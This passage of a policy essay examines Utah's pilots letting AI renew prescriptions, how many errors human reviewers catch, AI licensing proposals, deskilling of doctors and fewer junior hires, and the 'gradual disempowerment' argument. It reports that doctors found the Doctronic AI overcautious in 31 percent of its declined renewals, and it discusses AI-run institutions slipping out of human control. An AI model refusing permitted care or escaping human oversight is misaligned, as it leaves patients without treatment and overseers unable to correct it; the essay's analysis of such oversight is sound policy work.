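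These figures assume that a doctor recognizes every error, which the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect. If a single doctor noticed only half of the errors, the chance of finding one in the first 100 cases would drop from 63 to 39 percent. Nolla's second doctor would raise it to 53 percent if the two judged independently.

A system can also pass the 95 percent threshold by luck. One that doctors would disagree with in 8 percent of cases has about an 18 percent chance of getting five or fewer disagreements in 100. Legion Health's pilot for renewing mental health medication has to exceed 98 percent on its first 250 requests and 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

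How much this matters depends on the drug. The wrong acne cream will usually irritate someone's skin, but Doctronic's list includes the blood thinner apixaban, where mistakes are more dangerous. A schedule like Nolla's seems reasonable for acne but would be much too short for a drug where one error in 1,000 could kill someone.

### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of requests in the first five months, and that the company's doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals, so the second doctor agreed with the AI in about two thirds of those cases.

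This is encouraging, but a second look at disputed cases can't reveal errors that both the AI and the first doctor missed. The doctors also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, neither the AI nor the doctor would know about it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, lists better record requirements and outside validation of the data among the improvements to the pilot.

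Doctors thought the AI was overcautious in 31 percent of the cases it declined to renew, or almost 9 percent of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who now have to wait for a doctor, but the tuned system would not be exactly the one the doctors had tested. Doctors agreed with the AI's refusal in about 19 percent of all requests. If the tuned system approved one in 20 of those, it would wrongly renew about 1 percent of all requests.

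AI systems can change faster than human professionals, who are usually much the same a month after passing an exam. Doctronic's agreement anticipates regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, but its review stages are based on the number of patients and prescriptions, not on software versions. Repeating the whole first stage after every small fix would discourage companies from making fixes. A state could instead rerun a set of old cases after each update and restore full review only if the answers changed in important ways. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes to an AI medical device in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

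### Working under a doctor's license

Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor. In principle, this gives the doctor a strong reason to check it, because a mistake could end their career. The state also tells the public that the standards for these doctors are "untouched."

Under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to take action under several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who is "solely" the named prescriber and doesn't interact with the patient or other providers. The clause is understandable, since disciplining a doctor who never saw the case would turn that doctor into a moral crumple zone. But it also removes the main reason to expect that putting a doctor's name on a prescription will improve checking. As worded, the clause may not give the same protection to a doctor who reviews a renewal, so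 doctors could face less risk of discipline if they lend their names without reading the file.

Patients can still sue, and companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. An insurer that pays for errors has its own reason to ask how the company finds them.

A draft law that Utah officials published on November 24 would define the doctor's role more carefully. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that an "assistive" system could take no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A "directive" system could act first under an approved written protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" system could diagnose or prescribe without meaningful review. Meaningful review would require a licensed provider to evaluate each patient's output before the patient received it. Reviewing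 only a monthly sample, as in Nolla's third stage, wouldn't qualify.

Supervision of nurse practitioners is a useful precedent. These nurses have advanced training, but some US states let them prescribe only under a doctor's supervision. Morris Kleiner, an economist at the University of Minnesota, and three colleagues reported in 2016 that strict rules of this kind raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3 to 16 percent. They found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Both are crude measures of the quality of a checkup, and nurse practitioners have qualifications that an AI lacks. Still, the study suggests that mandatory supervision can raise the price of care without making patients measurably safer.

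### Bans, titles and proposed licenses

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Illinois still lets therapists use AI for paperwork. Utah chose a lighter approach in 2025, requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limiting what they do with personal information.

Title laws are narrower than bans. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using words or letters that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care. A company can comply by changing its advertising, so the law hardly affects the price of AI labor, but it protects people from trusting a chatbot because they think it has a nurse's training.

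A ban on therapy chatbots protects therapists from direct competition, but it doesn't stop anyone from discussing depression with a general chatbot. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) argues that slowing clinical AI encourages the spread of unregulated consumer tools. That is plausible for people who can't find or afford a therapist, but bad advice from general chatbots doesn't justify allowing it from therapy chatbots.

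A policy institute founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale wants states to license companies whose AI provides medical care. Under version 2.1 of its model bill, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would first get a two-year provisional license, then a full one if it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional license based on its own sworn statement.

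Granting a license automatically when the regulator misses a 90-day deadline is a serious weakness, because an understaffed regulator would license companies it had never examined. In its slides, Utah asks the medical board for help with about 40 new pilot proposals. An office that received 40 applications at once would have to decide one roughly every two days to meet the deadline.

Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. Iowa's, Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice," with power to investigate complaints and discipline companies. A lobbyist for a physicians' group told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that a trained person should remain as a safety check. The American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician at all, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

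A bill that Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI count as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). This would settle whether the systems in Utah's pilots need FDA approval, which Utah can't decide itself because a state can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

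### What licenses did for human professions

Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that about 29 percent of US workers needed a government license in 2008, up from about 5 percent in the early 1950s. Licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar unlicensed workers. Some of that gap may reflect skills the survey didn't measure, but Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated that licensing also reduces the number of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent.

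The evidence is mixed on whether customers get better service in return. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of 464 Air Force recruits who had grown up under different state rules for dentists. Recruits from states with stricter licensing did not have better teeth, though dental prices in those states were higher. In a 2020 study of an online marketplace for home repairs, Chiara Farronato and colleagues also found that stricter licensing raised prices without making customers more satisfied.

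Midwife licensing is the best counterexample. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied US laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by 6 to 7 percent. Many midwives then had little formal training, and mothers couldn't easily judge who was competent. Clinical AI may resemble midwifery more than home repair, because a patient can't tell from a fluent conversation whether the software has overlooked a dangerous drug combination.

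Kleiner and Evan Soltas weighed the costs and benefits of licensing in occupations that only some states license. They estimated that licensing destroys about 12 percent of the value that workers and customers get from the occupation, even though customers will pay more for a licensed worker. The estimate is weak evidence about medicine, because every state licenses doctors.

When licensing raises the price of human work, much of the extra money goes to the workers who hold licenses, but with AI it would go to the licensed company. Doctronic charges $4 for an AI prescription renewal and quoted $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. If one company had the only license, it could raise the price of a renewal well above $4 before many patients preferred the visit. AI labor would become more expensive, as it would under a tax, but the company would keep the money instead of the government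 and wouldn't have to spend it on checking the AI's work.

Getting permission has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. Utah's applicants go through outside review, provide a product for the state to attack in tests and show their insurance policy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. If all this cost $500,000, a company with a million renewals a year would spend 50 cents on each in the first year, while one with 10,000 would spend $50. The process hasn't kept young companies out so far, since Doctronic and Nolla are both startups, but it might if every state ran its own version. A test that many states accepted would keep most of the safety benefit at a much lower cost.

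### Losing a license compared with paying a fee

In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 tasks, a license fee of $2 per task would work like the $2 tax and leave the firm's checking unchanged. An annual fee wouldn't even change how many tasks the firm gave to the AI, unless the fee was high enough to make it stop using AI.

The threat of losing a license can make a firm check AI work more carefully, because the risk of suspension depends on the errors it misses. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are a month's work. If the firm checked carefully enough to catch every error, the AI would still save it $4,900 a month compared with using people, so a one-year suspension would cost it $58,800. The firm currently does not pay for $300 of the harm from each missed error. If each missed error had about a one in 200 chance of leading to suspension, the expected loss would be about $300, and the firm would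 check as if it were fully liable.

That result requires a company that expects to stay in the market. If the firm planned to leave in a month, the same threat would raise its catch rate from 40 percent to only about 45. The regulator also has to find errors and be willing to act on them. Licensing boards do punish people, but rarely. In November 2025, one practical nurse in Utah gave up a license and agreed not to reapply for five years, and the state suspended another's (Utah Department of Commerce, 2025). Harris and Byhoff (2017) found that US medical boards disciplined fewer than four in every 1,000 doctors a year.

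Revoking an AI's license would be harder than suspending a nurse because it would stop every copy at once. If an AI that renewed prescriptions for 100,000 patients lost its license, and each patient then needed ten minutes with a doctor, the appointments would occupy about 100 doctors full time for a month. A regulator might hesitate to revoke the license even after a serious mistake, and a company that expected this hesitation would have less reason to be careful.

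Utah's return to full human review is a more believable threat because patients keep getting their medicine while the company loses most of the saving from automation. At the $30 per ten minutes assumed earlier for a doctor's time, a $4 renewal pays for 80 seconds of review. A company in the first stage therefore has a reason to hurry its own doctors and to want them to agree with the AI. Utah needs outside auditors to examine cases that both the AI and the company's doctors approved. Otherwise, the threat will depend on the company finding errors it has little reason to look for.

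## Whether costlier AI preserves human skill and bargaining power

One long-run argument for keeping people in jobs that AI can do more cheaply is that people learn to judge work by doing it, so a country that automates the work may eventually run short of people who can check the machines. If Utah suspended an AI that renewed prescriptions for thousands of patients, for example, doctors would have to take the work back, which they could do only if they still knew how. Another argument is that work gives people bargaining power. Employers and governments have to take some account of the people they depend on, because those people can strike, refuse an order or report a crime. Neither argument has an obvious end date, unlike the case for slowing adoption while people learn about AI's harms.

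### How people lose the skill to check

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and cockpits, where a computer ran the process and a person took over when something went wrong. Operators who only watch lose their feel for how far and how quickly to move the controls, so a formerly skilled operator may overcorrect and send the process swinging above and below its target. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, so the person who takes over should be more skilled than average, but has had less practice than operators used to get.

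Understanding fades without practice, just as manual skill does. People most easily remember what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they build a working knowledge of a process only by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack their skills. The most successful automated systems might then need the most spending on training, because their operators get the fewest chances to learn.

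Catalini and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole economy and call it the "Missing Junior Loop." Junior staff do routine work, and some of them become the experts who can check it. If AI takes over the routine work, firms save money now but produce fewer experts later. In the model, the stock of human experience *S* changes at the rate

*δ* × *E*ᵞ × (*W* + *σP*)¹⁻ᵞ − *dS*.

Here *E* is the time people spend in education, *W* the time on routine work and *P* the time on simulated practice. The number *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the practice resembles real work. The weight *γ* is the importance of theory, *δ* sets the speed of learning, and *d* is the share of experience that people lose each year. Because the model multiplies education by practice, study alone builds no experience.

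If theory and practice matter equally, AI takes over three quarters of the routine work, and nobody uses simulators, experience eventually falls to half its old level. But if people lose 5 percent of their experience a year, it is still at 89 percent of its old level after five years and takes about 14 years to fall to 75 percent. A firm could therefore stop training juniors and see little change in the quality of its checking for a long time.

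### Doctors who used AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. According to the review, the study examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent after.

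The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It may also have other causes, since the researchers didn't assign patients at random and the season or mix of patients may have changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters wide.

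| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. The margins of error are consistent with a modest lasting loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. However, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

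Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would be less worrying in a planned return to manual work than in a sudden failure, when the first few days matter most. Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better quality measures in trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

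The doctors in these studies all kept performing colonoscopies themselves, and the software only highlighted areas for them to check. A claims handler who stops deciding claims altogether could lose much more skill, but none of these studies measured the effect of handing over a task entirely.

### Fewer beginners

The latest US employment data fit the first step of the missing junior loop. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15 percent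 a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the decline under the broadest set of controls becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and earlier declines probably had other causes. Still, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with their own work.

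France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

These changes would take years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 trainees a year, and half of them become experts after eight years and then work for another 25. The profession has 12,500 experts. If it cuts hiring by 20 percent, the number of experts stays the same for eight years and then falls by 100 a year. If the profession restores hiring once it notices the decline, it has to wait another eight years for the new trainees to become experts.

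Each firm has too little reason to prevent this, because the experts it trains can leave for a competitor. That is a better economic argument for government action than the lost wages alone. But hiring fewer beginners may not cause a shortage, since AI may help each expert check more work or teach trainees faster. There is also no sign so far that demand for experience is disappearing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice.

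### Jobs that teach and jobs that don't

A law can keep people in jobs where they learn nothing. In the equation from Catalini and colleagues, time spent checking AI output doesn't build experience. That is probably too strict, because reviewers who find out how their cases turned out should get better at judging them, though many never find out. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, and that people can write down numbers without noticing them. Someone who approves 300 files a day may learn just as little.

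People can still learn from a job after its original purpose is gone, as firemen on diesel locomotives did. They rode beside an engineer, and many later became engineers themselves. By contrast, a claims reviewer who works alone with software has no expert to watch and may never decide a case from scratch.

Review can also make the reviewer easier to replace. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse." When an expert corrects an AI's mistake, the correction becomes training data that helps the next version work without the expert. Refusing doesn't help much, because another expert will accept the fee. A human-review rule could speed this up by making firms pay for many corrections. The rule would then keep reviewers employed even as their work became less necessary.

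A tax on AI at least returns whole tasks to people, but it returns the tasks where AI saves the least money, which may not be the ones that teach the most. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 tasks, the $2 tax returns 100 tasks that people can do for $4.20 to $6.20 each. The firm pays about $100 extra to have people do them and $1,380 in tax on the 690 tasks that AI still does, for a total of about $1,480. If the law instead required the firm to give trainees a random 100 of the AI's tasks, the firm would pay about $790 extra, roughly half that total, and the trainees would see hard cases as well as easy ones. The tax costs society as a whole less, because the government can spend the $1,380 on something else, but it doesn't require the firm to give the returned tasks to beginners.

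### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Operators at one automated plant switched the process to manual at night without permission when no managers were there. Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because it worried that constant use of automation could erode their skills.

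Giving reviewers regular unaided practice costs much less than hiring another employee. For a reviewer who costs $60 an hour, two hours of practice a week cost about $6,000 a year. A full-time post costs $120,000 a year, so a firm could give 20 reviewers this practice for the same money. If they practice on real cases, the firm also gets some useful work from it.

Practicing without AI on real cases can harm the people involved, though. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in almost eight more patients per hundred when they used AI, so they would miss some polyps if they practiced unaided. They could practice on recorded procedures instead. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so their patients would lose little from unaided practice.

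Unaided work can also show whether skills are declining, but usually only across a group. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 procedures in each phase for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point change. A single doctor might take years to do that many without AI, but a group of 20 would need only about 35 each.

Simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, as Bainbridge pointed out, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. Catalini and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect AI-generated simulations to teach far more efficiently than ordinary on-the-job training, but in their own equation an hour of simulation never counts for more than an hour of routine work.

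Drills can keep today's experts competent, but they don't produce successors if firms hire no beginners. Somebody would have to pay people to practice before they were useful. The US government already does this for doctors by paying teaching hospitals through Medicare, and it could use revenue from an AI tax to do the same for other professions.

Supporters of keeping the jobs can reply that drills are easy to cancel. A firm notices at once when nobody does necessary work, but it may not notice for years that its reviewers have stopped practicing. But a law could require drills just as it can require staff, and inspectors could plant errors to test whether the drills worked. Drills therefore look like the better way to preserve skill, but they do nothing for bargaining power, because nobody depends on work done in a simulator.

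### Workers that institutions need

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI rebels. At present, people deliberately steer economies and governments by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they need people to function. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labor, governments rely largely on taxes from their citizens, and police forces and armies consist of people who can refuse orders.

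AI could weaken all of these ties. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs less from its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and used machines to keep order, would have even less reason to listen to the public. Companies that grew rich by replacing people could spend some of their profits lobbying against laws that protect workers. People might remain well off but have little say, or, in the worst case, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

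Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems' autonomy and ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. The taxes would support people's incomes and subsidize human participation in important sectors. The researchers expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around rules that cost them more money.

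The tax fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument because a government that depended on token taxes would resemble a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that citizens who rely on state payments give the state leverage over them. Using the revenue to hire people whose work the state needs would reduce this problem, but using it for a basic income wouldn't. A tax high enough to keep most people employed would avoid the problem, since it would raise little money from AI, but the taxes currently proposed are far too low for that.

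The number of people an institution needs also affects how likely someone is to report wrongdoing. Suppose each official who handles an illegal order has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. With 500 officials, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent. If AI does most of the work and only five officials sign off, the chance is about 5 percent. This assumes that officials decide independently, and a government that needs only five can also pick loyal ones. Even a poor reviewer may therefore have some value as a witness, if they can see enough to recognize a crime.

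A law requiring human review can create bargaining power directly. If an insurer can't legally deny a claim without a doctor's signature, doctors can stop every denial by refusing to sign, however good the software is. But this power lasts only as long as the law does, so it depends on a government that still answers to its citizens. Governments can also exempt themselves. The EU's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match has exceptions for some police and border uses, where a refusal could matter a great deal.

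### Objections to the disempowerment argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society heading for disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their account all make matters worse, whereas people organize and push back. People also act on what they expect, as when fear that a bank will fail causes a run that makes it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

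Recent events give each side some support. State legislators began introducing many more bills on technology and work before there was clear evidence of mass job losses, which fits Jedlička's view. But California's legislature weakened the review requirement in SB 947, and its governor vetoed other worker protections, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

Another objection is that gradual disempowerment isn't a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an Alignment Forum post, treats it mainly as a useful way of looking at two familiar risks: AI systems that don't do what people want, and a small group of people taking too much power. The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves.

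If the danger is a few people taking power, part of the case for human workers still holds, because soldiers, police officers, tax officials and employees of AI companies could refuse to help. That is a much weaker reason to keep a cashier beside a self-checkout machine. Cashiers could join a general strike, but a strike pressures a government only if the economy suffers without the strikers. If the machines run well alone, the government can suspend the staffing rule and wait out the strike.

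### Competition from abroad

Kulveit and colleagues warn that their measures would be much less effective if only some countries adopted them. Countries that kept people in charge would give up some of AI's benefits, and the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence.

Foreign competition is a smaller problem for preserving skill than for preserving bargaining power. If a hospital in Ohio has its doctors practice without AI for two hours a week, it won't lose many patients to foreign hospitals. But a software company that had to have people do much of its programming could easily lose customers to a foreign competitor that didn't.

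Keeping institutions dependent on large numbers of people could cost a country far more than drills would. If this policy reduced annual growth from 3 percent to 2 percent, the economy would be about 18 percent smaller after 20 years than otherwise, which many voters might accept. If AI made 10 percent growth possible and the policy held it to 5 percent, the economy would be about 60 percent smaller after the same period, and the country might struggle to defend itself.

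A government could limit the cost by reserving jobs for humans where refusal matters most, such as in courts, police forces and armies. But Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to be one of the strongest pressures pushing states toward AI. A country may be able to keep human judges and police officers on its own, but it may need an agreement with its rivals to keep human soldiers.
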